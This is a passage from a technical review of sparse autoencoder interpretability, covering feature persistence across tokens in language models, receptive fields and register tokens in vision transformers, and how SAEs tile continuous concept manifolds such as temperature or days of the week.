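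Persistence fell roughly as a power of the distance, with an exponent of about 0.32 in real documents and about 0.9 in the control. At 64 tokens, it was therefore about 26% of its 1-token value in real documents and 2% in the control. In real documents, it was still clearly above zero at 512 tokens, the longest distance tested. Most of the long-range persistence therefore depends on the document, not just the sentence.

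The control also makes it unlikely that the language model simply keeps a trace of every earlier feature, because such a trace should have survived a change of document. The model may instead keep representing a topic while the text supports it, or the words of each new sentence may activate the feature again. In the second case, a feature for cosmology could stay active over a whole article even if it depended only on the last three words, so persistence doesn't measure how much text a feature needs.

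Luo and colleagues then tested whether earlier codes help reconstruct later activations. They kept the SAE fixed and added a weighted copy of the code from τ tokens earlier. On Pythia-160M, this removed 0.89% of BatchTopK's remaining error at a distance of one token and 0.22% at 32 tokens. On Gemma, it removed about 0.40% at one token and 0.02% at 16. Codes from the mixed sentences did not help. The earlier context thus contains information that the SAE misses, but adding a weighted copy of an earlier code recovers very little of it.

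### A timescale for each feature

Persistent SAEs build this carry-over into the code. Each feature has a sparse activation a(t) at the current token and a state h(t) that also remembers earlier ones:

h(t) = λh(t − 1) + (1 − λ)a(t)

The SAE learns a separate λ between 0 and 0.999 for every feature and reconstructs the activation from the states, x̂ = Ah + c. Writing out the recursion gives

h(t) = (1 − λ)[a(t) + λa(t − 1) + λ²a(t − 2) + …]

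so the state is an average that gives less weight to older tokens. With λ = 0.995, the average spans roughly 1/(1 − λ) = 200 tokens, and a single activation of strength 10 adds 0.05 to the state, as in the earlier example. With λ = 0, the feature works as it does in a standard SAE. The reconstruction error determines where each feature ends up between these extremes.

Luo and colleagues used the same two language models and layers as Bhalla and colleagues, again with text from the Pile and about 20 active features per token. Most features learned a short memory. The table shows how much of an activation remains for a few values of λ.

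| λ | After 1 token | After 10 tokens | After 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13 (median, Pythia-160M) | 13% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.44 (95th percentile, Pythia-160M) | 44% | 0.03% | 0% |
| 0.918 (slowest example given for Gemma) | 92% | 43% | 0.02% |
| 0.999 (upper limit) | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

The values barely depended on the starting point or the length of the training sequences, but they increased with model size. The median for Pythia-12B was 0.34, which still corresponds to a memory of only a token or two.

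Features with a large λ often tracked topics, such as cosmology or cancer research, while those with a small λ often responded to fixed strings, such as "U.S. Pat. No.". To test this more systematically, Luo and colleagues joined exam questions from different subjects and trained a classifier to identify the current subject. The table shows the classifier's AUC on Gemma, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

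| Code | AUC with 1% of features | AUC with all features | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK, random features | 0.52 | 0.79 | 73% |
| BatchTopK, smoothed afterwards with λ = 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.91 | 33% |
| Persistent SAE, random features | 0.56 | 0.83 | 73% |
| Persistent SAE, slowest features first | 0.80 | 0.83 | 73% |

In the Persistent SAE, the slowest 1% of features contained nearly all the subject information, and Luo and colleagues found them without subject labels. But when the classifier could use every feature, smoothing the standard SAE's codes gave the best result. The standard dictionary evidently already contained the information, spread over many features and tokens. Smoothed codes are useless for reconstructing single tokens, but the original codes can be kept for that.

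The slow features' activations a(t) jumped more between tokens than those of standard SAEs, which agrees with Der and colleagues' observation that conceptual features fire at scattered positions. Only the states h(t) were smooth, and Luo and colleagues acknowledge that this is partly by construction.

The memory in persistent SAEs makes their code denser. About 22 features fire at each token, but around 480 states are nonzero on Pythia and 560 on Gemma. When the decoder could use only the 20 largest states, it explained 69% of the variance on Gemma, compared with 72% for BatchTopK. Slow features were also harder to describe from their activations at single tokens, scoring 0.79 on Gemma compared with 0.89 for fast features.

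In another experiment, slow features still indicated that an AI agent had read a malicious instruction hundreds of tokens earlier. Memory alone can't explain this for a feature with λ = 0.918, since almost nothing of an activation remains after 350 tokens. Luo and colleagues suggest that later tokens also reactivate the same features. If so, the language model itself has kept the information, or the information appears again in the later text.

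### Are the global features imposed?

One objection is that these designs find global features because they allow little else. Hoyer could make parts of faces larger or smaller by changing one setting, and changing the length of an average has a similar effect. Luo and colleagues raise a version of this objection against methods in which researchers decide in advance which features should carry context, saying that this introduces "experimenter bias".

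Bhalla and colleagues' own experiments support this. When they compared each token with a random one from the preceding 25 instead of the adjacent one, the classifier's accuracy at identifying the question rose by 0.11 and its accuracy on parts of speech fell by 0.10. The language model and its activations were the same, so the difference came from the choice of pairs.

The network may also never compute these averages. At the embedding layer, for example, the average depends only on how often each word occurs, so an SAE trained on these averages could find features for finance or biology before the network had processed any context. A topic feature may therefore describe the text rather than anything the network represents.

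Interventions provide some evidence against this. Der and colleagues added a feature's direction to every token of a turn and measured the effect on features in later layers. The measured effects correlated with the predicted ones, though less strongly for turn-averaged features than for per-token features. The network evidently responds to these directions, but that doesn't show that it combines them into a single representation of the turn.

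Defenders can reply that treating tokens as unrelated is also an assumption. Der and colleagues attribute this point to earlier work by Lubana and others, and Bhalla and colleagues argue that this assumption is why standard SAEs return shallow features. The mixed-sentence experiment shows that the assumption is false, since even standard features persist across a document, so a token-level SAE isn't a neutral baseline. But the assumption may do little harm, since adding an earlier code removed less than 1% of the reconstruction error.

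Persistent SAEs offer the fairest test because each feature can become either local or long-lasting in time. Most features stayed close to the current token, while a small group became slower and followed topics. This is better evidence that some features belong to a longer timescale than finding topics in an average, where brief features were unlikely to appear. Showing that the fast features are local in the text would still require a test like the one Liu and Han used for the receptive fields of ICA components.

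Researchers could also apply the mixed-sentence control to the averaging methods by training an SAE on averages of unrelated sentences. If it found just as many apparent topic features, those features would have to come from the method or from how the judge describes them. If the features disappeared, the original ones would depend on the continuity of real documents, although word counts could still explain them.

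## Vision transformers: where a feature fires and what drives it

Vision transformers offer a similar choice to text models between single tokens and summaries of the whole input. It is also easier to check what their features depend on, because the evidence is visible in the image. A vision transformer cuts an image into a grid of square patches and turns each patch into a token, a list of activations that the network updates layer by layer. Attention, the operation that moves information between tokens, lets any patch affect any other, so a patch token can depend on the whole image, whereas a token in most language models depends only on the text up to that point.

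### Ways to cut the activations

*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018) describes a layer's response to one image as a cube, with two axes for position and one for channels. Its examples come from GoogLeNet, an image classifier that runs the same detectors at every position. All the channels at one position show what the network detects there, but many concepts are mixed together. One channel across all positions shows where a single detector fires, but not what else the network detects in those places. Looking at each channel and position separately keeps all the information, but produces tens of thousands of numbers per image.

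As a compromise, the article flattens the cube into a table of channels by positions and applies NMF, the method that found parts of faces. In the notation X = AS, the channels are the variables and the positions are the samples, so each atom is a group of channels and its row in the code maps where that group is active. These atoms describe only one image, so the article computes a new set for each image.

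An SAE instead learns one dictionary for a large collection of images, and the analyst has to decide what counts as a sample. The table below assumes a million images with 256 patches each.

| Sample | Number of samples | What a feature's activations show |
|---|---|---|
| Patch token | 256 million | Where in each image it fires |
| Class token | 1 million | Which images it fires on |
| One output or average per image | 1 million | Which images it fires on |

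The class token is an extra token with no patch of its own. *Revisiting [CLS] and Patch Token Interaction in Vision Transformers* (2026) describes it as meant to capture global information, while patch tokens start out with local information. The third option uses a single vector for the whole image. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) uses all three kinds of sample with CLIP, a model that learns to match images with captions. Most of its SAEs learn from class tokens or from the final vector CLIP computes for an image, but its steering experiments use two random tokens per image.

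When patch tokens are the samples, a blue sky that fills half of a 256-patch image contributes 128 samples, while a small ball may contribute one. When class tokens are the samples, each image contributes one. This is similar to averaging over text, except that attention weights the patches unequally and can give most of the weight to the ball. A feature learned from either kind of token can depend on a small part of the image or on all of it.

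The two kinds of token also change differently with depth. In *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025), patch tokens had 300 to 700 active features each, while the class token had few at first and many more around layers 6 and 7. *Prisma* (2025) reports that the number of SAE atoms that never fire falls with depth for class tokens and rises for patch tokens. Both results fit the idea that information moves from the patches to the class token.

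### Tracing a feature back to the image

Researchers usually interpret an SAE feature by looking at the patches where it fires most strongly. This works well in the first layers. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025), which labels 6,600 features from three models by hand, describes a feature in the earliest layer that detects L-shaped corners, but only when the corner fits in a single patch. A feature in layer 5 fires on the foreheads of many different animals, which requires more context.

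Attention can also separate the place where a feature fires from the evidence for it. Let x_q be the token at patch q before an attention step, and w the filter of an SAE feature. Leaving out normalization and thresholds, the feature's activation at q after the step is

z_q = w·x_q + Σₚ α_qp w·(Vxₚ)

where α_qp is the attention that q pays to patch p, and V is a matrix that determines what information p passes on. Suppose q shows an empty floor and contributes only 0.2 by itself. If it pays 30% of its attention to a patch for which w·(Vxₚ) is 10, that patch adds 3. The feature then fires on the floor with a strength of 3.2, but 94% of this comes from elsewhere in the picture.

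Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, developed a method for finding this evidence. They used CLIP ViT-L/14, a vision transformer with 24 layers, and trained a Matryoshka SAE on each layer with 500 million patches from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. For feature k in image I, they define the effective receptive field as

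ERFₖ(I) = {(p, A(p | zₖ, I)) : p in I}

where A(p | zₖ, I) is the contribution of input patch p to the activation zₖ. The result is a heat map for one image, unlike Liu and Han's receptive field for text, which is a number of tokens.

There are several ways to estimate A. Han and colleagues mainly used AttnLRP, which starts with the feature's activation and works backwards through the SAE's encoder and the transformer. At each step, it divides the value among the inputs that contributed to it. They tested the resulting maps as follows:

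1. Rank the patches by their estimated contribution to the feature.
2. Start with a blank image and insert the original patches in that order.
3. Measure how quickly the feature's activation returns.
4. Repeat the test with the patches ranked by how strongly the feature fires on them.

The activation returned faster with the first ranking than with the second. AttnLRP also did better than three other attribution methods, and the maps helped a little even for features that fired on the same patches that drove them. This is good evidence that the method finds relevant patches, since the test changes the image and measures the effect.

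The test is weaker evidence about the size of a receptive field. As with the gaming component in GPT-2, a few patches may be enough to activate a feature that normally uses many more. A mostly blank image is also unlike the photographs CLIP learned from, so the feature might respond differently to the same patches in a normal scene. Han and colleagues could have counted how many patches it takes to restore, for example, half of the activation, but they used the test only to compare rankings.

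The heat map itself estimates contributions without changing the image. In 2025, Han and colleagues called their method Causal Feature Explanation. Their follow-up, *From Local to Global to Mechanistic* (Kim, Han and Kwak, 2026), renames it Concept-Anchored Feature Explanation and mostly describes the maps as "attributional evidence", which is more accurate.

### Despair and a roaring face

One feature that Han and colleagues describe seems to represent despair. In their main example, it fires most strongly on a patch of floor in the background, but the heat map highlights pills spilled elsewhere in the picture. Someone who looked only at the strongest patch could not tell what the feature represents.

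Han and colleagues report that the feature fires only when spilled pills appear together with a frowning face. If so, it depends on at least two regions, and neither is enough by itself. A heat map can't establish this, because it would also highlight both regions if the feature added their contributions. To test this, one would have to remove the face and the pills separately and check whether the feature stops firing in both cases.

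According to Han and colleagues, the "roaring face" feature activates only when eyes and a nose are present along with an open mouth. The relevant evidence therefore extends beyond the mouth, the most obvious part of the pattern, but still fits within a face. If the face is small, most of the picture may be irrelevant.

Other features depend on more of the image in some pictures than in others. Kim and colleagues describe one in layer 22 that seems to represent the number three. It depends on three round objects in one image, two dogs and a person in another, and the digit 3 on a ball in a third. Because the feature can depend on objects across a scene or on one small symbol, giving it a single receptive field size would be misleading.

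### Firing away from the evidence

Han and colleagues inspected the first 100 features in each layer and counted a feature as non-local if the patches where it fired most strongly did not match its heat map. Non-local features were rare before layer 9, and all of those were class-token features. The share of non-local features then rose to a peak of about 14% in layer 22.

This definition is about how far a feature's activation is from its evidence, not how much of the image the feature needs. As the examples below show, the two don't always increase together.

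| Feature | Where it fires | What drives it | Non-local by this definition? |
|---|---|---|---|
| L-shaped corner | On the corner | One patch | No |
| Whole face (hypothetical) | On the nose | The whole face | No |
| Knight's armour | Away from the armour | Metallic texture of the armour | Yes |
| Despair | On the floor | Spilled pills and a frowning face | Yes |
| Green image | On the class token | Green areas throughout the image | Yes |

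By this definition, a class-token feature is always non-local, because the class token has no position in the image. The early cases therefore provide little evidence about how much of the image those features use. The increase in later layers is more informative and fits the fact that attention can move information again in each layer. However, it doesn't mean that 14% of the features in layer 22 are global, or that the other 86% are local.

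The percentages are also rough. Han and colleagues judged the matches by eye and acknowledge that this is subjective. Even if the 100 features were a random sample, the true share in layer 22 could lie between 9% and 22%. The sample probably wasn't random, because the first features in a Matryoshka SAE tend to be more general than later ones, so the first 100 may overstate how common abstract, non-local features are.

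*Into the Rabbit Hull* (Fel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes another way a feature can fire away from its evidence. Fel and colleagues trained an SAE with 32,000 features on DINOv2, a vision transformer that learned from images without labels. For classes such as rabbits, foxes and cats, one of the three most important features was typically what they call an "Elsewhere" feature, which fires everywhere except on the animal. The feature disappeared when they masked the animal, although a heat map of its activations would suggest that the classifier relied on the background. Masking provides more direct evidence than attribution because it shows that the feature needs the animal to be present.

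### Patches that store information about the whole image

Some patch tokens in vision transformers have unusually large activations. Darcet and colleagues proposed that large models reuse patches with little information of their own, such as those in a plain background, to store information about the whole image. Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues tested this explanation on several models in *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026). They defined high-norm tokens as the 2% of each model's patch tokens with the largest activation vectors, and trained simple classifiers to use a single token to identify either the object in the image or the patch's position.

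| Model | Object, ordinary token | Object, high-norm token | Position, ordinary token | Position, high-norm token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 Giant | 50.0% | 68.3% | 45.5% | 7.6% |
| OpenCLIP Base | 59.2% | 69.5% | 6.8% | 8.2% |
| DINOv2 Small | 55.6% | 57.0% | 28.1% | 19.2% |

In DINOv2 Giant, a high-norm token is much better than an ordinary one for identifying the object in an image, but much worse for identifying its own position and worse for reconstructing the pixels of its patch. High-norm tokens mostly come from uniform areas, so information about the object must have reached them from elsewhere. This is strong evidence that some patch tokens carry information about the whole image.

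Some models don't follow this pattern. Position information doesn't decline in OpenCLIP Base, and DINOv2 Small has no distinct group of high-norm tokens, so its top 2% by norm differ little from the rest. In PVT-b2, a transformer that shrinks its grid in stages, high-norm tokens were worse than ordinary ones for identifying objects.

Ro, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Beyond Semantics*, examined what this means for SAE features. They trained SAEs on patch tokens from the final layers of three CLIP models, using four random patches per image. They then cut two crops from the same image, one shifted by a single patch to the right and down. Most patches appear in both crops with identical pixels, but their position in the crop and the border around them change slightly. For each feature, Ro and colleagues compared its activation maps M₁ and M₂ on the shared patches:

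score = average of EMD(M₁, M₂) / D

The earth mover's distance (EMD) is the average distance activation must move to turn one map into the other. The score divides the EMD by D, the diagonal of the shared grid, and averages the result over the five images that activate the feature most strongly. In CLIP-L/14, features counted as global if they scored above 0.20, which corresponds to a move of about four patches.

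By this measure, 4,881 of the 32,768 features in CLIP-L/14, or about 15%, are global. This is close to Han and colleagues' 14%, but the two numbers measure different things. The shift test measures how stable a feature's position is, not how much of the image the feature needs. A feature for outdoor scenes that fires equally on every patch would score zero, because its map would be the same in both crops. "Unstable" is a better name than "global" for the features with high scores.

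The unstable features mostly fire on high-norm tokens. In CLIP-L/14, their average activation was 172 on high-norm tokens and 2.7 on the others. High-norm tokens appear at different patches when the crop shifts, which explains why these features fire in different places. If the tokens carry information about the whole image, as Baxevanakis and colleagues found for several models, the unstable features probably represent some of that information.

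Ro and colleagues tested this by removing one group of features at a time, then training classifiers on the remaining activations to name the object in an image or to label each pixel. The table shows the percentage of objects named correctly and the pixel-labelling score, where higher is better.

| Model and task | All features | Without unstable features | Without stable features |
|---|---|---|---|
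| CLIP-B/16, naming the object | 74.8 | 75.5 | 64.9 |
| CLIP-L/14, naming the object | 80.8 | 81.3 | 78.3 |
| CLIP-L/14-336px, naming the object | 80.7 | 82.1 | 82.9 |
| CLIP-B/16, labelling pixels | 25.9 | 26.0 | 11.7 |
| CLIP-L/14, labelling pixels | 26.7 | 26.4 | 13.9 |
| CLIP-L/14-336px, labelling pixels | 24.9 | 24.0 | 15.5 |

The stable features clearly carry the detail needed to label pixels. The results for naming objects are harder to interpret. Removing the unstable features slightly increased accuracy in all three models, though it should have reduced accuracy if only those features described the whole image. This may be because the classifier used the average over all patches, so it could identify an object from many local details. In CLIP-L/14-336px, accuracy was highest without the stable features, so the remaining activations still contained much information about the object.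 Some of this information may come from the part of the activations that the SAE failed to reconstruct, which Ro and colleagues did not remove.

### Registers

To fix high-norm patches, Darcet and colleagues gave the model registers, which are extra tokens that correspond to no patch and start out empty. Baxevanakis and colleagues confirmed that DINOv2 Giant has much cleaner attention maps with registers. The model that Fel and colleagues studied has four registers, 256 patch tokens and one class token. They trained their SAE on all 261 tokens, so each feature could fire on any type of token.

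Fel and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activation was spread across tokens. Over 1.4 million images, they recorded the share pₜ of the activation that fell on each token t and calculated the entropy −Σ pₜ log pₜ. A feature that fires equally on all 261 tokens has an entropy of log 261, or about 5.6, while one that fires only on the four registers has an entropy of at most log 4, or about 1.4.

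Most features were not tied to particular tokens, but hundreds fired only on registers. These seemed to respond to properties such as motion blur, lighting, lens effects and artistic style, though Fel and colleagues inferred this from example images. Only one feature fired exclusively on the class token, and it fired for every image, so it probably just marks that token. The register-only features are better evidence for global features than those from a separate SAE for registers would be, because features in this shared dictionary could have fired on patch tokens instead. But firing on a register doesn't by itself show that a feature uses the whole image.

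In *Decoding Register Tokens Preserves Global Scene Details*, Drexlin, Hense and Dippel (2026) trained a decoder to reconstruct images from all of DINOv2's patch tokens and four registers. For newly generated images, they predicted the registers from the generated patch tokens. This lowered the FID, a measure of how far generated images differ from real ones, by 9.8% compared with a decoder that used only patches. The patches must already have contained the relevant information, since the registers were predicted from them, but the registers seem to make it easier to use.

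A large norm doesn't always indicate global information. *Registers Matter for Pixel-Space Diffusion Transformers* (2026) finds that in transformers that generate images, the tokens with the highest norms contain little useful information, while registers with moderate norms contain more varied information about the image.

In *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens*, Varma, Rufail and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of token using separate SAEs for layer 8 of DINOv2 Small. They describe the register features as mostly about high-level concepts and the high-norm features as mostly about background and texture. They also set the five most active features at a token to zero, replaced the token with the SAE's reconstruction, and measured how much the final patch tokens changed.

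| Tokens changed | Drop in similarity, five strongest features removed | Drop in similarity, five weakest features removed |
|---|---|---|
| Registers | 48.17% | 47.05% |
| High-norm patches | 0.31% | 0.28% |

Removing the weakest features had almost the same effect as removing the strongest, so the drop can't be due to what those particular features represent, even though it makes the register features seem about 150 times as important. Varma and colleagues also replaced whole registers with their average value. Replacing one had almost no effect, but replacing two reduced similarity by about half. The model evidently can't work normally without its registers, but this doesn't show that they store concepts. Swapping in the SAE's reconstructions may also have caused much of the damage, because they were fairly inaccurate, with a cosine similarity of about 0.63 to the original tokens.

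The comparison with high-norm patches is weak for another reason. Varma and colleagues selected the 2.37% of patch tokens with the largest norms, but Baxevanakis and colleagues found no distinct high-norm tokens in DINOv2 Small. Many of the selected tokens may therefore have been ordinary patches, which would explain why the features found there described background and texture. The result doesn't contradict the evidence from larger models that high-norm patches carry information about the whole image.

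### Features that change layer during training

The studies above examine fully trained networks, where non-local features are more common in later layers. In *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training*, Järve, Khajuria and colleagues (2026) investigated whether features stay in the same layer during training. They trained a small 12-layer vision transformer on ImageNet for 300 epochs (passes through the data). They saved the class tokens from each layer at many points in training and trained a separate 960-feature SAE on each set.

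To follow a feature, Järve and colleagues compared how strongly it responded to the same test images at different layers and epochs. They used two measures and kept the higher score. One applied the original SAE to the other layer or epoch, and the other looked for the most similar feature in the SAE trained there. For each epoch t, they then calculated the feature's average layer

mₜ = Σ ℓ·P(ℓ, t)

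where P(ℓ, t) is larger for layers ℓ in which the feature is easier to recognize. A feature counts as having migrated if this average moves by more than one layer between the start and end of its active period, provided that it isn't spread over many layers.

Features moved mostly towards earlier layers, and mostly early in training. For some starting points, they moved by about 2.5 layers on average. No more than 4% of the features from any one starting point moved towards deeper layers. Features in deep layers settled before those in early layers. Järve and colleagues found the same broad pattern when they trained the network on a smaller version of ImageNet with ten broad classes.

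The features also became more specific. Järve and colleagues found that the share of active features responding mainly to a single class of object rose from 8% after one epoch to 33% after 300 epochs. A feature's type had no clear relation to how far it moved.

"Migration" here means that a feature becomes easiest to recognize in a different layer. The network may not have moved the computation, because a feature can remain visible in the residual stream for several layers. Choosing the best match among 960 features can also produce some similarity by chance. The study used only class tokens, so it doesn't show whether features in patch tokens move the same way, or whether a feature depends on more or less of the image after it moves.

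## Concepts that vary continuously: one shared set of features or many local ones

The previous sections were about how much of the input a feature depends on. A feature can also be local along a concept's range. For example, a feature for cold weather covers only one end of the temperature scale. Such a feature may reflect how the network represents temperature, but an SAE can also produce it by splitting one continuous variable into many features.

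### A few dense variables or many sparse ones

Suppose an image model represents objects with two variables, how tree-like they are and how large they are. Every object has some value for both, so neither variable is sparse. An SAE trained on these activations may learn separate features for bushes, houses and firs instead of the two variables, because the L1 penalty is lower if each kind of object has its own feature.

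| Object | Tree-likeness | Size | L1 cost with two shared atoms | L1 cost with its own atom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bush | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.70 | 0.54 |
| House | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| Fir | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.80 | 1.27 |

Giving an object its own atom never increases the sparsity penalty, because a vector's length can't exceed the sum of the absolute values of its entries. With a larger dictionary, the SAE could also separate small bushes from large ones.

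Some interpretability researchers therefore suspect that SAEs list the common cases in the data and miss the variables the network computes with. If later layers use only tree-likeness and size, they can handle combinations of the two that never occurred in training. The fir feature would still activate on firs, but the later layers would not compute with "fir".

One reply is that variables that are dense within one subject can be sparse across all text, because language models deal with many unrelated subjects. The size of an animal, for example, doesn't matter in a passage about Latin grammar. A limited dictionary also can't hold an atom for every combination of attributes. If 50 attributes are enough to describe 1,000 animals, learning the attributes takes 950 fewer atoms than learning each animal separately. How finely an SAE divides a range should therefore depend on how many atoms it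 has and how many it can use at once.

### Covering a circle

A network might arrange the days of the week in a circle, since Sunday is as close to Monday as Monday is to Tuesday. Take a circle of radius 1 around the origin, n atoms of length 1 pointing in evenly spaced directions, and non-negative weights, as in most SAEs.

If only one atom can be active, the best weight for a point at an angle φ from the atom is cos φ, which leaves an error of sin φ. The worst points lie halfway between two atoms, so the largest error is

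sin(180°/n)

If two atoms can be active at once, three atoms 120° apart can reconstruct the whole circle exactly, because every point lies between two of them. When neighbouring atoms are α radians apart, the average L1 penalty is 2·tan(α/2)/α.

| Atoms | Largest error, one active | Largest error, two active | Average L1 cost, two active |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.87 | 0 | 1.65 |
| 7 | 0.43 | 0 | 1.07 |
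| 36 | 0.09 | 0 | 1.00 |

If only one atom can be active at a time, reconstructing the circle precisely takes many atoms, each covering a small arc. If two can be active, using more than three atoms doesn't reduce the error further. An L1 penalty still favours more than three, because atoms that point in very different directions partly cancel, but adding more than seven helps little.

Each of the three atoms is active over 240° of the circle, while each of 36 atoms is active over 10° if only one can be active at a time. An SAE could therefore return broad or narrow features for the same circle, depending on its sparsity setting.

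### What each encoder can cover

The calculation assumes the best possible code for each point, but an SAE has to compute its code in one step. Hindupur and colleagues describe this step as a projection. The encoder first computes a list of scores, v = Wx + b, and then finds the closest code that its design allows:

g(v) = the code s in the allowed set that minimizes ‖s − v‖²

The allowed set contains all non-negative codes for a ReLU SAE, but only those with at most k nonzero entries for a TopK SAE. ReLU features therefore turn on independently of one another, while whether a TopK feature turns on depends on the pre-activations of the other features.

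Activations that lie on a straight line illustrate the difference. Let the activation for temperature t be x = (1, t), and let three filters score it −t for cold, 0.5 for mild and t for hot.

| Temperature t | Active features, ReLU | Active feature, TopK with k = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | Cold, mild | Cold |
| −0.3 | Cold, mild | Mild |
| 0.3 | Mild, hot | Mild |
| 1 | Mild, hot | Hot |

The filters are identical, but the "mild" feature is active everywhere in the ReLU SAE and only in the middle in the TopK SAE. No choice of filter would confine the feature to the middle in the ReLU SAE, because each ReLU feature is active on one side of a flat boundary, and a straight line crosses such a boundary at most once. JumpReLU SAEs, which raise the threshold for activation, have the same limitation.

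ReLU features can cover a middle band if the line is curved. Suppose the activation is (t, t²) instead. A feature with the score

(a + b)t − t² − ab = (t − a)(b − t)

is positive only between a and b, although it is a weighted sum of the two coordinates plus a constant. On a circle, a threshold of 0.90 similarly limits a feature to an arc of about 51°, a seventh of the circle. Curvature is therefore what allows a ReLU SAE to divide a range into local pieces.

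Hindupur and colleagues say that TopK SAEs suit concepts that lie in different directions and have the same number of dimensions. They designed another SAE, SpaDE, for concepts that differ in their number of dimensions and can't be separated by flat boundaries.

### Capture, shattering and dilution

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, give these possibilities a common framework. They assume that each activation is a sum of points from a few manifolds:

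x = Σ mᵢ, with one point mᵢ from each active manifold Mᵢ

For example, one manifold might hold temperatures and another the days of the week, and the activation for a sentence about a cold Tuesday would be a sum that includes a point from each. If every manifold is a straight ray from the origin, this model reduces to the usual assumption behind SAEs. Bhalla and colleagues call the general version a working model and do not claim that real networks follow it exactly.

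Two dimensions matter for each manifold. The intrinsic dimension is the number of values needed to specify a position on it, which is one for a circle. The embedding dimension k is the size of the smallest flat space that contains it, which is two for a circle. An SAE captures a manifold with precision ε if there is a fixed set S* of at most k atoms such that

‖x − Σ sᵢaᵢ‖ ≤ ε for every point x on the manifold

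where the sum runs over the atoms in S*. The same few atoms then work for the entire range, like the axes of a map.

Bhalla and colleagues prove that capture is possible under three conditions:

1. Exactly k of the dictionary's atoms span the flat space that contains the manifold.
2. The largest overlap μ between any two atoms in the dictionary, measured as the absolute cosine of their angle, is below 1/(2k − 1).
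3. The SAE reconstructs every point on the manifold with an error of at most λ.

An idealized decoder then captures the manifold with an error proportional to λ. The low overlap prevents other atoms from substituting for the right ones, so their total weight stays small and omitting them adds little error. The guarantee weakens as μ approaches the limit, because the bound on that weight contains the factor 1/(1 − (2k − 1)μ).

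The theorem has little bearing on the SAEs in common use, however. For a circle, it limits the overlap between atoms, μ, to 1/3. This excludes the three-atom solution, whose atoms are 120° apart and overlap by 0.5, and the seven-atom solution, whose neighbouring atoms overlap by 0.62. The theorem covers two atoms with weights of either sign, since its idealized decoder, orthogonal matching pursuit, allows negative weights. With non-negative weights, two atoms reach less than half of a circle around the origin. Bhalla and colleagues acknowledge a gap between the idealized decoder and a trained encoder, and the sign of the weights is one reason for it.

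They contrast capture with what they call tiling, in which different atoms cover different parts of the manifold. Tiling comes in two forms, shattering and dilution.

| Regime | Atoms for the whole manifold | Atoms active at one point |
|---|---|---|
| Capture | About k | All of them |
| Shattering | Many more than k | One or very few, with little overlap between regions |
| Dilution | Many more than k | Several, in groups that change gradually and overlap |

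The 36 atoms with one active at a time are an example of shattering. Place cells in the hippocampus work similarly, each firing when an animal is in one part of its surroundings. In dilution, several atoms describe each region redundantly, so no single atom or small fixed group represents the concept.

### Forty-eight known shapes

To test when each regime occurs, Bhalla and colleagues built artificial activations from known manifolds. They used eight types of shape, including circles, spheres, Möbius strips and line segments, with six variants of each. They scaled the 48 shapes to equal size and placed each in a random orientation in a 128-dimensional space. Each sample was the sum of points from four shapes, with almost no noise. They then trained TopK SAEs with 512 atoms on two million samples, allowing between 3 and 25 active atoms.

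Each shape was scored by how much of its contribution remained when only the k atoms that best explained it were kept. This score was highest with about four active atoms. With fewer, the SAE shared atoms between unrelated shapes, and with many more, redundant atoms fired for every point (dilution).

Four active atoms are too few to capture the shapes exactly, though. The shapes have an average embedding dimension of about 2.6, so a sum of four shapes needs roughly ten or eleven active atoms, while an SAE with four has only one per shape on average. The peak is the best compromise among the settings tested.

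The test is also mild in that its 48 shapes could fit in the 128 available dimensions without overlapping, since they have 126 dimensions in total (counting a line segment as one). Their random orientations do make them overlap, but a language model probably has to store far more concepts than could fit without overlap.

### Temperatures, days and years in Llama

For real activations, Bhalla and colleagues used layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, a language model with 4,096 channels. They wrote prompts in which one value changes, such as the temperature in a sentence about the weather, and recorded the activation at the last token. Under PCA, the activations formed a smooth arrangement, with similar values close together.

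| Concept | Arrangement | Last token of the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature | Line | Same in every prompt |
| Age | Line | Same in every prompt |
| Colour, from hex codes | Paraboloid | Same in every prompt |
| Day of the week | Circle | The day |
| Year | Helix | End of the year |

They also checked that the network uses these arrangements. They moved an activation step by step from the average for one temperature range to the average for the next, and the network's probabilities for words such as "freezing", "warm" and "hot" changed smoothly.

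Bhalla and colleagues then trained five types of SAE on 500 million tokens of the Pile: L1, JumpReLU, TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka. The dictionaries had 32,768 or 65,536 atoms, and the researchers analyzed only SAEs that explained more than 85% of the variance. None of the types captured the manifolds compactly. The reconstruction of a manifold kept improving well beyond k features, and each added feature mainly filled in one region. The researchers conclude that the SAEs were in the dilution regime.

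The shapes of these regions reflected the SAEs' designs. For the days of the week, TopK features divided the space by angle, while L1 features had flat boundaries, as Hindupur and colleagues' analysis predicts.

*Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a summary by the interpretability company Goodfire of its own study, gives an example from the temperature line. A feature labelled as cold weather fires at one end and one labelled as extreme heat fires at the other. Someone who read only the first label would have no reason to suspect that the feature was part of a temperature scale.

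The evidence from temperature is stronger than the evidence from days. Each day prompt ends with the day itself, so separate features for words like "Wednesday" would appear to tile the circle even if the SAE had learned nothing about weeks. Token-level SAEs have many such single-word features. Temperature prompts always end in the same word, so a feature that distinguishes cold from hot at that word must depend on earlier text.

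Years show both problems. Most SAEs had some features for the final digit, which fired on every tenth year, and others for the decade. The final-digit features are local in one coordinate of the helix but spread over the whole range of years. They may also just be token detectors, since Llama 3 splits numbers into groups of up to three digits, which would normally make the last digit of a four-digit year a separate token.

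### Regrouping the pieces

If an SAE has divided a manifold among many features, one can try to find the features that belong together. Comparing the directions of their atoms doesn't work well, because atoms on opposite sides of a circle point in opposite directions, and the two axes that capture a circle can be orthogonal.

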